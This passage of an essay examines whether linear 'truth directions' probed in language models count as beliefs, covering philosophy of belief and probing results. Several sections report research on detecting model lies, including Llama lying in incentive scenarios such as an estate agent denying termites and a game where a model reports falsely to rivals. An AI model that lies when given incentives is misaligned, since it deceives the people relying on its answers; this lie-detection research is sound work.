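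He also argues that people can have beliefs without applying the standard of truth. Priscilla, a committed pragmatist, thinks she should represent the world in whatever way is most useful. Oliver has read that positive thinking prevents cancer and now judges all his thoughts by how optimistic they are. Both obviously still have beliefs. Strong and depressing evidence still makes them pessimistic, which might suggest that they secretly accept the standard of truth. Sinhababu answers that, by the same reasoning, anyone who lapses into wishful thinking would secretly accept a standard that permits it.

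Priscilla and Oliver are much less of a problem for regulation than for the standard of correctness, because their beliefs still respond to evidence, whatever they think about how beliefs ought to work. The Waterloo student is a problem for the claim that regulation is sufficient for belief, though regulation could still be necessary.

### Whether belief has an aim

Owens objects to the word "aim" by comparing belief with guessing, which does aim at truth. Suppose a quiz show offers $1 million for correctly saying whether the earth's population exceeds 7 billion (Owens was writing in 2003), and the contestant has no idea. She should guess, since only a guess can win. If the show offers clues and has a time limit, she has to judge how long to wait for better evidence, weighing her aim of getting the answer right against her other aims, as people do with any purpose.

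The prize money makes it sensible for her to guess that the population exceeds 7 billion, but not reasonable to believe it, and she cannot make herself believe it by thinking about the money. Owens concludes that belief has a standard of correctness but no purpose. Saying that belief aims at truth probably just repeats that false beliefs are incorrect.

Owens's comparison also complicates Williams's argument. A person who knows roughly how tall he is cannot sincerely guess that he is seven feet tall, even for $1 million, because he would no longer be trying to get the answer right. So an aim can limit what people do at will. But a guesser can make an ordinary guess by deciding that the evidence is now good enough for her purposes, and Owens thinks nobody can form an ordinary belief this way.

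Steglich-Petersen (2017), in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*, answers that people do weigh the aim of belief, but at an earlier stage, when they decide whether to take up a question. A teacher who knows she would have to scold the pupil who broke a window may decide that she would rather not find out who did it. If she does take up the question, though, the aim of believing the truth excludes the unpleasantness of scolding as a reason for any particular answer. Similarly, once somebody has resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it has good reviews, only the reviews matter in deciding whether to go.

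Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof objected that deciding whether to pursue a question is different from deciding what to believe about it, and that Owens was writing about the second decision. Steglich-Petersen agrees that the two decisions are different, but holds that the aim a person takes up in the first constrains her in the second. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof were not persuaded, and replied in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims* (2017).

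Most of the regulation theory holds whoever is right. Velleman and Steglich-Petersen both allow that a mechanism without intentions can regulate beliefs, and one can describe such a mechanism without calling its function an aim.

### Belief as the ground of make-believe

In *The Motivational Role of Belief*, Van Leeuwen agrees with Velleman that imaginings can guide action directly. He gives the example of pretending to be a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade, using a pen as the gun. On Nichols and Stich's account, he would need to believe that he would or might shoot a professor who gave him a bad grade. Van Leeuwen says he has never believed anything of the kind, though he has played games in which he pretended to shoot people.

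But Van Leeuwen does not accept that believing and imagining play the same role in action. As a boy he was fighting imaginary monsters with a stick when his friend Chris, who was crossing a field of mud, shouted that he was stuck. Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris, and Van Leeuwen ignored the monsters and went to pull him out. His imaginings had guided his behaviour only while he believed he and Chris were playing. His belief that the mud was real guided his behaviour the whole time, and was one reason he had suggested magic instead of wading in.

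Van Leeuwen calls belief the "practical ground" of imagining. Beliefs can guide action in any setting. They also represent which setting the person is in and inform her decision to act on what she imagines there. Imaginings do not play these roles for beliefs. Van Leeuwen builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on accepting a claim in a particular context. For example, a builder who suspects he will get good deals on materials may still budget as if they will be expensive, but he does not act that way in casual conversation.

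Sinhababu likewise holds that the different functional properties of believing, imagining and assuming are enough to distinguish them. *Aiming at Truth* raises the possibility of using both how a state forms and its role in motivation, which seems more promising than using either alone. Hume's man acts as if he were falling, but his imagined fall fails the test of regulation because it persists even though he knows the cage is secure. The Waterloo student's imagining passes that test, but however accurate it is, it does not take over the role of her beliefs that she is in a classroom doing an exercise.

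### What could regulate a language model's states

If beliefs must be regulated for truth, a truth direction can mark what a language model believes only if the states it picks out are regulated for truth. This doesn't require the model to have intentions, since training could play the role that natural selection and education play in Velleman's account.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token better across a huge collection of text. Emily Bender and colleagues, and separately Murray Shanahan, have argued that a system that only predicts words has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always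 wrong tend to die before they reproduce. A network that can calculate that 17 × 23 is 391 will predict the next digits correctly in many texts it has never seen.

Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models have beliefs. They point out that some environments put little pressure on a creature to be accurate, and some even select against having beliefs. They consider it largely an empirical question whether predicting text favours having beliefs.

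The main reason for doubt is that people often write false things, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those too. Suppose 100 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is". Of these, 80 continue with "Canberra" and 20 with "Sydney". For each document, training imposes a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The table gives the average penalty for three hypothetical models.

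| Model | Probability of "Canberra" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the frequencies | 0.8 in every document | 0.50 |
| Nearly certain of the truth | 0.99 in every document | 0.93 |
| Recognises which writers are mistaken | 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the writer | 0.01 |

Pretraining does not reward truth as such. A model that cannot tell the documents apart does best by matching how often each answer appears in them. If 80 of the writers had made the mistake, the model would do best by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.8.

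The third model does far better than the others, and it needs information about who is writing and what such people think. It may also need the facts, because they explain why atlases, airline timetables and reports from parliament are consistent with one another. A model might therefore store both the truth and the common mistake. Its output would not reveal this, because it would continue a mistaken tourist's post with "Sydney" whether or not it had also stored the truth.

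Levinstein and Herrmann warn that a probe trained on true and false sentences might pick out "true and commonly believed", or "accepted by the scientific community", instead of truth. In pretraining, what people commonly believe may be at least as useful to a model as what is true.

A belief can be learned from other people's statements, which is how most people learned the capital of Australia. But a person can also check a statement by observing the world. Pretraining on text corrects an error only if the error leads to bad predictions, so a mistake that every writer shares could survive unless it conflicted with something else in the text.

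Developers usually train models further after pretraining, and some of this training rewards accurate answers. If a calculation or a computer program checks the answer, a popular mistake gets no reward, which creates a pressure toward truth that prediction alone does not. If a human rater checks it, the reward depends on what the rater thinks is true. Both methods reward the answer, so they could change what the model outputs without changing which claims it stores as true.

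Both kinds of training normally end before the public uses the model. After that the weights are fixed, and new evidence cannot erase anything stored in them. Shah and Velleman's account can partly accommodate this, because they decide whether a state is already a belief by asking whether it *has been* regulated for truth. People have many beliefs from school that nothing has tested for decades. But Shah and Velleman also say that evidence against a belief tends to extinguish it. In a model with fixed weights, contrary evidence can at most stop a stored claim from having its usual effects while the evidence is in the prompt.

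This leaves regulation by the prompt itself. If a prompt contains a news report that Australia has moved its capital to Perth, the model may start to answer "Perth". It may give the same answer if the prompt just tells it to *suppose* that the capital has moved. In the first case the model could be revising a belief based on evidence, and in the second it could be working out what follows from a premise, as the mathematician does when she supposes that there is a greatest prime.

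Levinstein and Herrmann propose a source of uncertain statements for training probes that illustrates the difficulty. Their prompt describes an urn containing six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which somebody draws a ball at random, so the statement that the ball is purple has a probability of 0.4. A model whose internal state matched this probability would have used the prompt correctly. But the urn does not exist, so the match would show only that the model can follow a description.

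Evidence differs from a premise in that its force depends on its source. Someone who believed a report that Australia's capital had moved to Perth should go back to believing it is Canberra after learning that the report came from a hoax site, but someone who was only supposing that the capital had moved has no reason to stop. If a model can tell a hoax site from a government announcement, yet its truth score for "Perth is the capital of Australia" rises equally after either, the model is treating the report as a premise.

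## One truth direction across many subjects

Comparing a model's response to a hoax with its response to a genuine report requires a truth score that still works on sentences unlike those used to derive it. For several years, researchers didn't know whether any score did, and much of the difficulty came from sentences containing the word "not".

### Collecting the activations

A researcher starts with a few hundred sentences built on one template, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. She runs each sentence through the model by itself and saves the activation at one layer and one token, usually the full stop. She subtracts the average of all these activations to remove what the sentences share, such as being about cities. She then finds a direction using either method from the toy model, the difference of averages or a trained logistic probe, named for its use of the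 sigmoid function. She tests the direction on sentences about another subject.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a reason for reading a model's activations at the full stop. They asked models from Meta's Llama 2 family to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". It moved when they copied activations over the city's name or the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It also moved when they copied activations over the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the model seems to store a summary of the whole claim.

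The two methods give different directions partly because other features interfere. Suppose that truth runs along one direction and an unrelated feature runs along another that is not at right angles to it. A logistic probe tilts away from the unrelated feature to separate the training sentences more cleanly, so it no longer points along truth. The difference of averages doesn't tilt, which matters when researchers use a direction for steering.

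Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe might find a separating direction in almost anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Four kinds of probe then got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on new sentences about animals, whereas all four got 1.0 with the real weights.

### Searching without labels

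Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which sentences were true. They answered each question both ways, producing pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

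[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that output 0.5 for every input would satisfy the first term perfectly. The formula doesn't indicate which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The averages exclude a sixth model, which had seen most of the datasets in training. When the prompt opened with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

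But a probe can satisfy the formula without detecting truth. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it gets a perfect score of zero. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by averaging the two halves of the pairs separately and subtracting each average from its own half. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, using plain sentences and their negations. Most of their probes still detected the "not" and were 50% to 57% accurate, where 50% is the minimum possible. They also object more generally that many properties obey the same rule. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is not both.

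### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled data but used simpler sentences. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on claims about what Spanish words mean. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so this accuracy is hard to explain by surface features of the sentences. Probes in the 7-billion-parameter version generalised less well.

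True sentences are often the ones a model would predict, so the probes may be detecting likely text rather than truth. Truth and likelihood can differ in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. Across negated Spanish translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and on some datasets these did worse than chance at telling true from false.

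They then steered the model by adding each direction to its activations at the end of a false translation, and asked it to label the translation. They added just enough to raise the probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. A result of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false translations "TRUE" as confidently as it does correct ones.

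| Training sentences | Method | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| City locations and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.18 |
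| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The difference of averages steered better throughout, even though both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In the smaller model, the number-comparison directions classified truth almost perfectly but barely changed the labels. The likely-text direction was poor at classifying truth in general but surprisingly good at steering. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true Spanish translations are also nearly always the likely ones, but they list it among their open questions. The experiment is decent evidence that something along these directions affects the model's verdicts, but it measured only the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". It didn't test whether the model would reason or act as if the false translation were correct.

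### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann had also rebuilt an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains a small neural network on labelled sentences. Their probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts outside their training data, but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negations of such facts. That is worse than guessing, so the probes often got negated sentences backwards. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to only 53% to 60%.

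Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. They approximated the activation of a sentence as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for one with it. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

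Marks and Tegmark had already guessed that something like t_P might track how closely the terms in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so a feature that tracks association can match truth on affirmative statements but not on negated ones.

A probe trained only on plain sentences finds the sum t_G + t_P, because the two directions always vary together in its data. The table shows an example with invented lengths of 1 for t_G and 2 for t_P, at right angles, and leaves out the topic average.

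| Sentence | Activation | Score along t_G | Score along t_G + t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | t_G + t_P | 1 | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −t_G − t_P | −1 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | t_G − t_P | 1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −t_G + t_P | −1 | 3 |

The summed direction ranks the plain sentences perfectly but completely reverses the ranking of the negated ones. In general, a true negated sentence scores |t_G|² − |t_P|² along this direction, so the probe gets negated sentences backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences fixes this because t_P cancels out of the averages.

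Bürger and colleagues trained a truth classifier on Llama 3 8B using five topics and tested it on a sixth. It was 94% accurate, but an ordinary logistic probe trained on the same balanced sentences did just as well. The accuracy on simple sentences therefore came from the balanced data, and the new method did not improve it. The new method was modestly better on sentences joined by "and" or "or", at 75% against 70%. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues was 82% accurate on the unseen topics, so it does not always fail as it did in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests.

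### Layer by layer

Bürger and colleagues used only the layer where true and false sentences were furthest apart. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and reported mainly on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Six of their nine sets of sentences were about the locations of cities, ranging from plain facts to counting problems, and the other three were about arithmetic.

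Probes trained on plain city facts were almost perfect on other plain city facts from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. Bürger's two directions explain this change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage the model passes through on the way to a more general direction. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same rotation in Llama 2 13B, where the directions for plain and negated city facts start out opposite, become perpendicular and end up aligned.

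This also complicates a result about model size. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences and counted how many of six topics they also worked on when the sentences were negated. The count was zero for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and six for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. To count as working, a probe only had to beat chance (an AUROC above 0.5). They also probed the smaller models at around layer 12, where t_P and t_G are level in Llama 3.1 8B. More capable models may well represent truth more consistently, but some of the failures in smaller models could come from probing them at too early a layer.

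The choice of layer does not explain everything, however. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layers of a 60-layer model, where Poulis's results suggest that probes should have few problems with "not". Only 550 of their more than 16,000 training sentences were negated, and many of the rest were less uniform than sentences built from a template about cities. Either could have hurt their probes, but nobody seems to have established which did.

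### Counting, sums and being asked

The direction weakens when the model has to work out whether a sentence is true. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is easy because the model can check both cities without counting. A probe trained on two-city lists like this got nearly perfect scores on new ones, but only 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained on five-city lists got 0.82 on them. Most of the drop already appeared with three-city lists.

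Arithmetic was similar. True and false sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, became separable in later layers than true and false statements about cities. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Yet the direction for one-operation sums, read at layer 25, classified simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96, so the model seems to represent truth similarly in the easy cases of both subjects.

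Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the harder problems. The wrong answers in their arithmetic problems were off by at most 10, so rough estimation would not help much. If a model reads a three-step sum without working out the result, it has no belief about whether the equation is right, and a good belief detector should find nothing. Poulis and colleagues reply that a probe can partly read the five-city lists, so the model must have some information about the answer. But the probe scored 0.82 on those lists, so the model may not have much.

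The wording of the prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple city facts were nearly perpendicular to those for the bare sentences. Transfer from arithmetic to city facts still improved, from 0.96 to 1.0 for one-operation sums. Adding a nonsense phrase or an instruction to read the sentence changed the direction less and did not improve transfer in the same way.

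When the prompt kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare sentences, so being asked about a sentence does not by itself seem to change how a model represents truth. The word "Answer" comes just before the model responds, and Marks and Tegmark found that activations there directly encode the coming answer. A probe at that position may be reading the "yes" or "no" the model is about to output, rather than an assessment it makes of every sentence it reads.

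### Why a model would encode truth at all

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a general truth direction arises because true sentences tend to appear together, as do false ones. A model that detects one falsehood in a document can then better predict the next one.

For evidence, they used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2% of the events did not happen, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, since a truthful article can mention something that didn't happen.

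Their toy model makes the argument more precise. Each training text contains two subjects with an attribute after each, such as a country and its capital. In a fraction ρ of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out which kind of text it is reading saves, when it predicts the second attribute, an average of

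H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. That is 1 bit if half the texts are correct and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a small network learned to separate true from false along a line. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps, and the separation appeared at around 7,500.

The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and compares it with the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector, while a mismatch leaves a long one. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. As a result, it predicts the second attribute with more confidence after a match than after a mismatch. "True" here means only that the attribute usually follows the subject in the training data, so a common misconception would also count as true.

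Ravfogel and colleagues tested for the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language somebody speaks. The probability the model gave to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then added three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11, and the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. The truth direction therefore appears to carry part of the false sentences' influence. Because they changed every activation in that layer, including those over the false sentences, the experiment doesn't show whether the model now treated those sentences as true or just became more confident in what it had learned. They describe their mechanism as one of several possible origins.

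### How general it is for plain assertions

One direction can separate true from false in short statements of well-known facts, across subjects as different as geography, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. It also works for statements containing "not" if the training data are balanced or the layer is late enough. It is less accurate for statements containing "and" or "or", and much less accurate for statements that involve counting. Whether it extends to fictional or ethical claims is a separate question.

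Subjects also have their own markers of truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other kinds of statement. A reader of an online summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G could be a combination of narrower features that would no longer occur together in, say, French text. Bürger agreed that nobody could rule this out without testing every kind of text. Marks and Tegmark likewise accept that their sentences do not rule out Levinstein and Herrmann's worry about common beliefs.

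The widest generalization so far was to replies that Llama 3 8B wrote itself. Bürger and colleagues gave it 26 scenarios, each in two versions, one with a reason to lie and one without. In one scenario, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Their classifier, trained only on simple factual sentences, sorted 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for a logistic probe. The house is invented, so the agent's denial is false only because the prompt mentions termites. In cases like this, a direction learned from facts about the real world was tracking what was true within a fictional scenario.

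## What a truth direction must do to count as a belief box

The estate agent's termites exist only in the prompt, yet a truth direction could distinguish lies about such things from honest replies. Someone who reads about an invented house believes that the house in the scenario has termites, without believing that the termites are real. The model may likewise have represented only what was true in the scenario, so the result need not count against treating the truth direction as a belief box. What the result shows depends on how closely a truth direction resembles a belief box, and on what a belief box would do in the same situation.

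### How a direction compares with a box

A belief box gives one mark to everything a person believes. A truth direction similarly scores any sentence the model can read on one scale, including sentences nobody has considered before. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States. Most people have never asked themselves this, but they would say at once that he wasn't. Philosophers call this a tacit belief. A literal list of stored sentences would leave it out, but a probe can score it like any other. A belief box need not be a container, so it doesn't matter that a direction isn't one.

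Most of a person's beliefs are not on her mind at any given moment, and she still believes that Paris is the capital of France when she is asleep. Philosophers call these standing beliefs, as opposed to occurrent beliefs, which are active now. A probe can read activations only while the model is processing text. Chalmers locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its standing ones in its weights. He describes how Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. Despite that failure, the edit changed something closer to a standing belief than a truth direction could be.

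At best, then, the direction marks "a kind of occurrent belief" (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*). A single score is also weak evidence about the standing belief behind it. Smolin and Wilder treat the response to a prompt as a measurement of an underlying belief, and some prompts measure it better than others.

The more serious difference is that Nichols and Stich identify a box by its causes and effects, whereas researchers identify a direction by its correlation with labels. Steering can add evidence about a direction's effects, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that probes and interventions together can establish that a model has a representation, but it leaves open whether that representation is a belief.

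### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein criticized truth probes, then proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) four requirements for what a better probe should find: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs should help explain why models perform well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. Accuracy doesn't separate belief from supposition, because researchers measure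 it on plain statements, without asking the model to suppose anything. On those statements, a representation of whatever the model is currently taking for granted would be just as accurate.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. As in the method of Burns and colleagues, a sentence and its negation should get probabilities that add up to about 1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". But suppositions fit together too. Let c(p) be the model's degree of belief in p, and c(p | s) its degree of belief in p on the supposition that s. Then

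c(p) + c(not-p) = 1

c(p | s) + c(not-p | s) = 1

for any s to which the model gives some chance of being true. The same holds for the other laws of probability, so a check for coherence cannot tell what the model believes from what it merely accepts given s. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge something similar when they list "true at world w" among the properties other than belief that satisfy coherence.

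Uniformity means that the same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. People can suppose things about any subject, so a mark of supposition could be as uniform as a mark of belief. A frame is the setting against which somebody judges a claim, such as reality, a story, an assumption or another person's point of view. If the requirement covered frames as well as subjects, it would even favour the wrong candidate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes "Peter Pan can fly" among its true claims, as a fictional truth. A direction that gave this sentence exactly the same score as a fact about gravity would be uniform across frames, but it would be a poor mark of what the model believes about the world.

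Use means that the model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it generates its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model's answer gets worse. But suppositions also affect answers, or nobody could reason from them. Requiring a role appropriate for belief would exclude suppositions if researchers could test for that role. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that researchers mostly can't, because nobody has a good overall picture of how a model generates its output. For example, true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, but the two models' outputs would be very different.

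*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a case in which a language model, Minerva-7B, seems to use a claim without believing it. The model tends to reject the claim that London is the capital of France when a prompt states it openly and then asks for the truth, but tends to go along with it when asked "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" A false claim can therefore influence an answer even though the model would correct it if asked.

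A representation of what holds in the current frame could do well on today's tests of all four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change as it reads a prompt, which is where believing and supposing should differ most.

### Three readings of the truth score

Azaria and Mitchell's training data included claims like "Penguins can fly". Suppose a truth probe gives this sentence a high score in some context. On the *belief reading*, the score means that the model believes penguins can fly. On the *frame reading*, it means that the claim is true in the current frame, which might be a cartoon. On the *answer reading*, it means that "yes" is the answer the situation calls for, whether or not penguins can fly.

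Testing the belief reading requires an independent way to establish what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer its ordinary helpful persona consistently gives when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. It then discards the questions that the persona gets wrong. This makes sense in a study of whether probes can recover knowledge that a model's answers contradict. But a study of belief should keep those questions, because they are the ones where the model's belief differs from the truth.

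*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows with a simple game that ordinary training data cannot rule out the answer reading. The prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the number truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true number is always the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained on those trials gets the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is A, its AUROC for the answer is 1 − A.

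In a Gemma model that had learned the game through rewards, A was about 0.006, so the supposed truth probe almost perfectly detected the false answer that the game called for. A probe trained on both kinds of trial still recovered the true number, so the information had not disappeared, but the prompt states that number and the probe may just have read a copy of it. A probe trained on facts about cities could also be detecting either the truth or the answer to give, since the true answer about Paris is normally also the one to give.

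The table shows what each reading predicts for "Penguins can fly" in five contexts, for a model that starts out believing that they can't.

| Context | Belief reading | Frame reading | Answer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence by itself | Low | Low | Low |
| "Suppose that penguins can fly" | Low | High | High |
| A story about a flock of flying penguins | Low | High | High |
| Credible reports that penguins can fly | Higher | Higher | Higher |
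| "Answer every question falsely" | Low | Low | High |

The sentence by itself is close to the probes' training data, and the readings agree on it. The belief reading differs from the others on the supposition and the story. Both are worth testing because a supposition usually comes with an explicit label, whereas a story may go on for pages without repeating that it is fiction. The answer reading's prediction for the story depends on any question being about the story, so that "yes" is the right response. If the prompt asked about real penguins instead, this reading would predict a low score.

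The instruction to answer falsely is meant to separate the frame reading from the answer reading. The frame is still reality, in which penguins can't fly, but following the instruction means saying that they can. The separation isn't perfect, because a model might treat the instruction as setting up a make-believe world where everything is reversed, and then the frame reading would also predict a high score.

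The row for credible reports separates a belief box from a mechanism that only compares sentences with stored facts, even though all three readings predict some increase there. Such a mechanism would give a low score in every row.

Another possibility here is that the probe is detecting likely text, a concern that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also raises. A sentence about penguins flying is more likely in a story where they have already taken off.

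### Comparing supposition with evidence

The most informative comparison is between supposing a claim and learning it. Let p be "Penguins can fly". A researcher measures its truth score after neutral text, after an instruction to suppose p, and after evidence for p, and calculates two changes:

S = score after supposing p − score after neutral text

E = score after evidence for p − score after neutral text

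If the direction marks belief, S should be near zero and E should be clearly larger. If it marks what holds in the current frame, S should be large, and probably larger than E, because a supposition is temporarily treated as certain, while evidence usually leaves some doubt. If it marks whether sentences match stored facts, both should be near zero.

The sigmoid function from the toy probe helps show how large E might be. If the probability it gives were the model's degree of belief, the score would be

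score = ln[c(p) / (1 − c(p))]

Evidence that is L times as likely if p is true as if p is false should then raise the score by ln L. Suppose a model gives the claim that penguins can fly a probability of 0.001, which is a score of about −6.9. It then reads a report that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The score should rise by 4.6 to about −2.3, but this raises the probability only to 0.09. The model would still be right to say that penguins can't fly, even though it had responded to the evidence correctly. If the probability had started at 0.3, the same report would have raised it to 0.98.

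Real probes aren't calibrated in this way, so these figures are only a guide. Judging by them, penguins are probably a poor choice for the experiment. A claim about which the model has a weak opinion, such as one about the population of a small town, would be better. The researcher should also ask the model about the claim to check that the evidence changed its opinion. If it didn't, a small E can't be used to judge the direction.

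The prompts for believing and supposing should contain the same sentence, introduced by something like "Biologists have confirmed that" in one and "Suppose for the sake of argument that" in the other. Otherwise, a difference in how often the prompts repeat the claim could be mistaken for a difference in attitude. The researcher should also score some unrelated claims. If supposing that penguins can fly raises the score of "Paris is in Spain" as much as the score of "Penguins can fly", the prompt has shifted scores in general.

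Consequences of p, such as "Penguins can escape from seals by taking off", are less useful for telling belief from supposition, because a supposition can have the same consequences as a new belief for as long as it lasts. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2020) treats supposing as provisional belief revision, in which a person temporarily accepts a claim and adjusts her other opinions to fit.

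Supposing something does not always lead to the same conclusions as learning it, because there are two kinds of supposition. Someone who supposes that penguins *do* fly should conclude that the zoology textbooks are wrong, just as she would if she learned it. Someone who supposes that penguins *could* fly has no reason to conclude this, since the textbooks would presumably have said so in that case. A researcher could therefore give a model credible evidence that penguins fly in one prompt and ask it to suppose that they could fly in another, then score "Zoology textbooks are wrong about penguins" after each. The score should rise only after the evidence. This would show that the model had treated the two prompts differently, even if the score for "Penguins fly" rose after both.

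Later text can also help distinguish a supposition from a belief. If the prompt goes on to say "Now back to the real world", a supposition should end, while a belief based on evidence should remain. Revealing that the report was a hoax should end the belief but not the supposition, as in the example of Australia's capital.

Even with a real belief box, the score might rise briefly after a supposition. On the Spinozan theory, people automatically believe every claim they encounter, and rejecting one takes a further, effortful step (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). If something similar happened in a language model, the score might rise in early layers and fall again in later ones. It would then be fairest to compare S with E after the score has settled. People may not be a perfect standard here either. Psychologists have studied the difference between believing and supposing in people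 directly, as in Zhao, Crupi and Tentori's (2012) paper subtitled "Learning versus supposing".

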